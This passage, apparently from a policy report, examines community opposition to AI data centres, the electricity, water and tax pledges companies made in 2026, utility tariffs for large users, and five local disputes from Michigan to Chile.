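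Dutch opponents had more direct influence. Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer paused new data centres in 2019 and allowed them again in 2020, with limits on their location and power use. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a small town east of Amsterdam, approved a very large data centre for Meta. A local party that opposed it won the council election three months later, and Meta dropped the plan that summer. The national government had meanwhile paused other hyperscale projects, and it later confined them to parts of two northern municipalities.

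Pauses in both countries led to rules about where developers could build and on what terms. New York's pause has the same stated purpose. But an American developer can go elsewhere more easily than a Dutch one, because it can try another state without leaving the country.

### Are blocked projects lost, moved or resubmitted?

The three trackers' published totals don't show how many blocked projects return, so the evidence comes from single cases. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it. The developer had sued the township, which settled. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers elsewhere have also begun fighting back with some success.

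It can be hard to tell whether a project has moved elsewhere, as Apple's experience in Ireland shows. In 2015 the company announced two data centres, one in Athenry in the west of Ireland and one in Denmark. Objectors delayed the Irish one with planning appeals and court cases until Apple abandoned it in 2018. Apple built the Danish one, but it had already planned to do so, so the Danish centre was not simply a replacement for the Irish one.

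The amount of investment a country finally loses depends on how many cancelled projects would otherwise have opened and how many reappear elsewhere:

lost investment = value cancelled × share that would have opened × share not replaced

Suppose that half of the $260 billion would have been built, and that developers replace half of that at other American sites. The loss is then:

$260 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $65 billion, or about 2% of the $3 trillion planned

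If developers would have built 10% of the cancelled projects, in line with Freed's figure, and replaced half of those, the loss would be $13 billion. If they would have built 90% and could replace only a tenth of those, it would be $211 billion, or 7%. Nobody has measured either share. Moving a project can still be costly, as delaying a mine is.

### What investors and company filings say about the risk

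Companies have begun to warn investors about the backlash. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which warned that social disruption from AI could lead to "governmental or regulatory restrictions or prohibitions" on its use. In an October 2025 filing, Microsoft said more specifically that community opposition and local moratoria could delay its data centre construction. Lawyers include many unlikely risks in such disclosures to protect companies from lawsuits, and the disclosures rarely estimate what a risk would cost. Still, Microsoft evidently regards local moratoria as more than a public relations problem.

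Some analysts are worried too. Investors often raised the backlash in meetings with strategists at the bank Morgan Stanley, who singled out job losses and electricity bills as the main concerns. Another bank, Jefferies, wrote that opposition and cancellations were "sapping confidence" among investors. In *Data Center Backlash Comes to Texas*, the construction economist Gaus (2026) expected the August audit to cool the market.

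Investors have kept funding AI companies despite local opposition. That is reasonable if they expect disputes to remain local, like AGL Energy's at Gloucester. A statewide pause in Georgia or Texas would be more serious because it could delay many of a company's sites at once.

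## What have AI companies offered host communities, and has it worked?

In early 2026 several leading AI companies promised that their data centres would not raise their neighbours' electricity bills. Some also promised to save water, train local workers or pay full property taxes. Nobody has shown that such promises win approvals. Residents get their firmest protection from electricity rates that state regulators approve and can enforce, but technology companies have sometimes opposed those rates.

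### The promises of early 2026

Microsoft was the first to promise to shield utility customers from the costs of its data centres. It did so on 13 January, hours after President Trump urged technology companies to "pay their own way" (Plautz, 2026, *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs*). OpenAI followed on 20 January with a plan to pay for energy upgrades at the sites of Stargate, its programme of very large data centres. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details of both plans were unclear. Anthropic made its promise on 11 February, while the White House was discussing a similar one with large technology companies (Plautz, 2026, *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*). On 4 March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer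 Protection Pledge.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | Pay rates that cover the full cost of its electricity | Pay for the extra power and grid upgrades its sites need | Pay for all grid upgrades and cover estimated price rises | Supply or buy new power, and pay for it even if unused |
| Water | Replace more than it uses | Favour cooling systems that use little water | Use water-efficient cooling | Nothing |
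| Taxes | Seek no cut in local property tax rates | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Jobs | Train local people for construction and operations | Open training academies | Expects hundreds of permanent jobs | Hire and train locally |
| Secrecy | Publish water use for each region | Plan openly with utilities and regulators | Nothing | Nothing |

None of these promises is a contract with residents, and none comes with an independent inspector or a penalty for breaking it. A promise can become binding if the company writes it into an agreement with a town or a utility.

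Microsoft's is the most detailed. In Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), the company argues that it would be unfair for such a profitable industry to ask the public to pay for its electricity. It also promises to cut its "water-use intensity", the water it uses for a given amount of activity, by 40% by 2030. That would not necessarily reduce its total use. If the activity tripled:

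3 × 0.6 = 1.8

Microsoft would then use 80% more water than before. Its promise to return more water than it takes, in the same water district, would matter more to a dry town. The tax promise covers local property tax rates but not the sales tax exemptions that many states give data centres.

Microsoft cites Quincy, Washington, where it has built more than 20 data centres since 2008, as an example of what a town can gain. The city's poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023, and it has a new medical centre. Other employers and a growing national economy may have contributed to the decline in poverty, and few towns will get as many data centres.

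OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) leaves most of the details to a separate plan for each site. OpenAI quotes the mayor of Abilene, Texas, who said the data centre there would use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. That is about 0.14% of the city's annual use. But OpenAI relies on partners such as Oracle and the developer Related Digital to build and supply its sites, so residents who want an enforceable promise would usually have to get it from one of those partners.

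Anthropic goes furthest on bills. It promises to pay for the upgrades that connect its data centres to the grid. Where it has not added enough new power, it promises to work with outside experts to estimate how much its demand has raised prices, and to cover the increase. These promises apply to data centres that Anthropic develops with partners. For capacity it rents in existing ones, it says only that it is "exploring further ways" to deal with the effect on prices. This gap is large because Anthropic has done much of its computing in data centres owned by Amazon and Google.

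None of the four includes a promise to stop using non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which local officials agree to keep a project's details secret, often including the company's name. Planning openly with a utility does not help residents if the utility cannot tell them which company is behind the project.

### The White House pledge

The *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Federal Register, 2026) states that the companies "guarantee" their data centres will not increase household electricity costs, but they agreed only to "voluntarily negotiate" special rates with utilities and states. The proclamation sets out no way to hold the companies to account, although one speaker at the signing told Trump they were making themselves "accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people" (White House, *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, 2026).

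Ari Peskoe, director of Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, said the pledge "does nothing to help consumers" because states control electricity rates. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, which quotes him, adds that a state that sets stricter terms risks losing the investment to another state.

Trump extended the pledge to utilities, developers and governors on 23 July. By then at least 187 companies and 23 governors, all Republicans, had signed, according to *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (Boak and Daly, 2026). The expansion brought in the utilities that propose electricity rates and the states that approve them, but the pledge remained non-binding. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a Californian consumer group, complained that technology companies were signing the pledge while opposing state bills that would force them to keep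 it.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in September to protect households from data centre costs. Analysts cited in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) thought the bill would mostly reinforce what states were already doing, and doubted that the Senate would pass it before the November elections.

### How a tariff for large users works

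States have mainly acted through tariffs, the prices and conditions that a utility sets for a class of customers and a regulator approves. A utility may build power lines for a data centre that then uses much less electricity than planned, or never opens. The utility still has to recover the cost, so it charges its other customers, including households.

Suppose that a data centre reserves 200 megawatts (MW), and that the lines to serve it cost $24 million a year. The data centre ends up using only 50 MW. If it pays in proportion to its use:

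data centre: $24 million × (50 ÷ 200) = $6 million

100,000 households: $18 million, or $180 each

If a tariff makes it pay for at least 85% of what it reserved:

data centre: $24 million × 0.85 = $20.4 million

100,000 households: $3.6 million, or $36 each

The 85% comes from a tariff that the utility AEP Ohio introduced in July 2025. Contracts under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* last up to 12 years, including as many as four for the data centre to build up to full use. A customer can leave early only once five years have passed after that build-up, and must then pay three years of minimum charges. Companies without strong credit and plenty of cash must also put up a guarantee worth half of all the minimum charges they will owe, so that the utility can still collect if they go bankrupt.

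After AEP Ohio began asking for these commitments, its forecast of new demand fell from 30,000 MW to about 5,700 MW, according to The Highland County Press. The utility told The Marietta Times that the tariff had filtered out speculative projects (*AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026). The tariff may also have driven away some serious projects that found easier terms elsewhere. Either way, AEP Ohio's customers are less likely to pay for lines that nobody will use.

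Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement that created this tariff. They proposed an alternative that would have shifted more of the cost to households, according to *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), a summary by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's official advocate for residential customers. All four signed the White House pledge less than a year after the tariff took effect.

Wisconsin shows how a regulator can improve on a company's offer. In January, Microsoft described a rate proposed by the utility We Energies as a model for other states. OpenAI's plan relies on the same utility's rate for a site in Port Washington. In April, the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin removed an option that would have let data centres pay only 75% of the cost of some power plants, extended the minimum contract to 15 years, and lowered the threshold for the rate from 500 MW to 100 MW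 (*PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff*, 2026). Microsoft praised the ruling (WisBusiness, *Regulators reject proposal to have ratepayers share data center power plant costs*). One commissioner credited "large and loud engagement" from the public with getting the utility to reconsider transmission costs.

These terms are becoming stricter across the country. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group studied 55 tariffs for large electricity users, Utility Dive reports. The average minimum contract length was five years in tariffs proposed before 2025 and 12 years in later ones.

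### Costs that a tariff can miss

A tariff can charge a data centre for the power line it needs. But data centres also compete with households for electricity, which raises the wholesale price that utilities pay and pass on to everyone.

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 planned projects in Texas. In one representative case, the projects added 1.64 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour a household used. Wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. For a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month:

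wholesale prices: 1,000 × 1.64 cents × 0.68 = $11.15 a month

transmission: 1,000 × 1.64 cents × 0.32 = $5.25 a month

Even a tariff that charged data centres for every new transmission line would leave the household paying the $11.15. In the model, allowing new gas plants near the data centres cut the total increase to 0.92 cents, so a promise to bring new power could save households more than a promise to pay for transmission lines. Those plants would also pollute the neighbourhoods around them.

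In August the grid operator PJM asked federal regulators to approve a plan for new users of 50 MW or more that have not secured their own supply. From June 2027, these users would lose some of their power when the grid was under strain. PJM would also stop buying reserve capacity for them, which should lower costs for everyone else. In *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, Chilsen (2026) welcomes the plan on behalf of an Illinois consumer group but warns that it depends on states to decide who pays.

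In much of the country, a promise not to raise bills may have cost companies little. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that every 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. Capacity grew by 160% in the average customer's state between 2019 and 2024, which implies a 6% cut. Developers prefer states with cheap power, so low rates could be a cause of data centre growth rather than a result. To avoid this problem, the researchers predicted growth from the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947, which should have no direct effect on power prices. The highway plans were a fairly weak predictor, and the researchers warn that supply shortages could reverse the result. *Tailored for Scale* (2025), a study for Amazon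 by the consultancy E3, found that the Amazon data centres it examined paid utilities at least as much as they cost to serve.

### Five disputes

**Saline Township, Michigan.** The developer Related Digital wanted to build on farmland, but the elected township board voted four to one against rezoning it in September 2025. Related Digital and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The board settled within weeks because it feared an expensive defeat. OpenAI and Oracle did not confirm that the site was for them until the end of October. The settlement included limits on noise and water use, and about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects, which is less than 0.1% of the project's $16 billion cost. State regulators then approved the project's electricity contracts without a full contested hearing,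 and the public could see only heavily redacted copies. OpenAI says the project is paying for new battery storage and that the arrangement is designed to avoid raising other customers' rates, but residents could not check this.

**Caledonia, Wisconsin.** Residents first knew this project by a code name, and Microsoft identified itself only weeks before the village board's scheduled vote. Most people who spoke at public meetings objected. In October 2025 Microsoft withdrew, citing community feedback, and said it would look for another site in the area. It did not offer Caledonia a redesign. Microsoft was already building in neighbouring Mount Pleasant, in the same county, which approved 15 more of the company's data centres in January 2026.

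**Tucson, Arizona.** Officials in Pima County signed non-disclosure agreements about Project Blue, a proposed data centre, and the county's supervisors approved a land sale in June 2025 without naming the company that would use it. Reporters later found a county document that named Amazon's cloud business. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, offered to pay for a pipeline to bring recycled water to the site. Hundreds of people came to public meetings that summer. The project could get city water only if the city annexed the land, and in August the city council voted unanimously against annexation. Beale returned with a design that used far less water and did not need the council's consent. In December the state's utility regulator approved the project's electricity contract.

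xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024, and several city council members learned of it only around then. It was running within months, powered partly by gas turbines that did not yet have air permits. The site is close to mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had heavy industry. County health officials held a public hearing on the turbines in April 2025 and approved 15 of them in July. xAI promised to build an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, and the city set aside a quarter of its property tax revenue from the project for nearby neighbourhoods. The data centre kept operating, and xAI later installed more turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, where neighbours also objected.

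**Santiago, Chile.** During a long drought, Google applied for environmental approval for a data centre in the district of Cerrillos that might draw up to 169 litres of groundwater a second. A local group found the figure in the application and campaigned against the project. Google received its permit in 2020 after agreeing to change the cooling system, but in February 2024 an environmental court partly revoked the permit because officials had not properly considered climate change. That September, Google said it would restart the application with air cooling, which uses little water but more electricity.

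Developers in Tucson and Santiago offered designs that used much less water only after residents objected, although the technology already existed. They could probably have avoided part of the dispute by proposing these designs first. The cases differ in how much power residents had. Tucson's council could refuse city water, while Saline Township's board could refuse only until the developer sued. xAI's neighbours got a hearing after the data centre was running, when officials could restrict the turbines but had little chance of moving the site.

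Microsoft withdrew from Caledonia, much as SKB left the Swedish municipalities that voted against its nuclear waste store. A developer may earn some trust by leaving when people object, but only if residents elsewhere hear about it.

### Do better promises win more approvals?

No published study appears to compare approval rates by developer or by type of commitment. The closest, *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026), matches 2,191 data centre projects to 603 local restrictions and examines when resistance succeeds. Counties were most likely to adopt their first restriction within six months of a project's announcement, and restrictions adopted that early were the most likely to halt construction.

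Projects in counties that restricted data centres early, without any recorded protest, fell furthest behind on construction. Officials can evidently act before residents organise, although protests in places with little local news may be missing from the records. Miklian found that people in such places often did not hear about a project during its first six months. A company may therefore benefit from using a non-disclosure agreement to keep a project quiet during that period, which helps explain why companies are reluctant to promise openness.

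A fair test of the promises would need a record for each project of:

- who the developer and the eventual user were, and when residents learned their names
- what the company offered on bills, water, taxes and jobs, and whether it made the offer before or after people objected
- whether the offer became a contract, and who checked it
- what officials decided, and whether the company later built there, moved or gave up

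Miklian lists some of the documents this test would require, such as approvals that spell out revised terms, and notes that only a long follow-up can confirm that a developer has abandoned a project. By a standard statistical rule, researchers would also need about 390 projects with a given commitment and 390 without it to reliably distinguish a 60% approval rate from a 50% one.

Even then, researchers would have to compare towns that were equally hostile at the start, because companies may save their best offers for the places most likely to refuse. Suppose a company wins four of ten hostile towns with a generous offer and eight of ten friendly towns with an ordinary one. The generous offer appears to halve its chances. But if the company would have won only two of the hostile towns without it, the offer doubled its chances there.

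National polling offers little evidence that the companies' offers have worked. The Annenberg surveys recorded a sharp rise in opposition by summer 2026, after Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House had all made their announcements. Opposition might have risen further without the announcements, and many respondents had probably never heard of them. Even residents who had heard of them might reasonably have waited to see their next few bills before changing their minds.

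### Late offers and the pipeline comparison

Critics object to the timing of companies' offers as well as their content. Residents in Georgia told researchers for *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026) that they wanted developers to consult them early and provide formal benefits in proportion to a project's size. The study also reports that some developers file the same proposal in several places at once to see which will approve it fastest or offer the most generous incentives. In Wisconsin, the NAACP (2026), a civil rights organisation, and its allies told regulators that companies had planned many of the state's data centres without input from the communities involved.

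Others think the companies talk too much about money. In July, Trump told governors and executives to convince their communities that data centres would make them rich, and warned that if they turned the money down, "somebody else is going to take it". Kevin Book, who runs the energy research firm ClearView Energy Partners, says in Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* that companies earn a social licence from people by "listening to their concerns and helping them process emotions", not by telling them they will be better off. Book is right that a promise of tax revenue does not answer a complaint about noise. But companies can listen sympathetically without changing anything, and a resident worried about her well needs a limit on pumping more than help with her emotions.

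Jane Kleeb, who helped lead Nebraska's fight against the Keystone XL oil pipeline, now works with opponents of data centres. She told Axios that many developers leave residents feeling unheard, and that pipeline companies also used to blame a few unnamed "bad actors" for the industry's reputation. If such companies exist, she said, the industry should name them and propose rules to restrain them. That would help the public tell careful companies from careless ones, but a trade association may not want to embarrass its members.

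Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, which represents about 50 companies, replied that "we're catching up". He said the coalition was working on how to show that it is committed to talking openly with communities, paying a fair share of power costs and using water efficiently. Companies can also fairly argue that a developer still negotiating for land may have no firm design to show residents, though this is less convincing once officials are preparing to vote.

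The comparison with pipelines has limits. Opposition to data centres has grown faster, and Kleeb said her side took years to build its coalitions against Keystone XL. A pipeline has to cross every county on its route, while a data centre needs only one place to accept it. But pipeline companies can often legally force landowners to sell access to their land, a power data centre developers usually lack.

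Opponents eventually stopped Keystone XL, but most oil and gas development continued. Book pointed out that states generally responded to public anger with stricter rules on fracking and sometimes higher taxes, rather than shutting the industry down. His colleague Timothy Fox expects more state legislators to consider rules on data centres' power and water use in 2027, and to try to repeal the centres' tax exemptions. If these measures passed, the industry would have to pay by law for some of what companies now offer voluntarily, and careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage for offering it.
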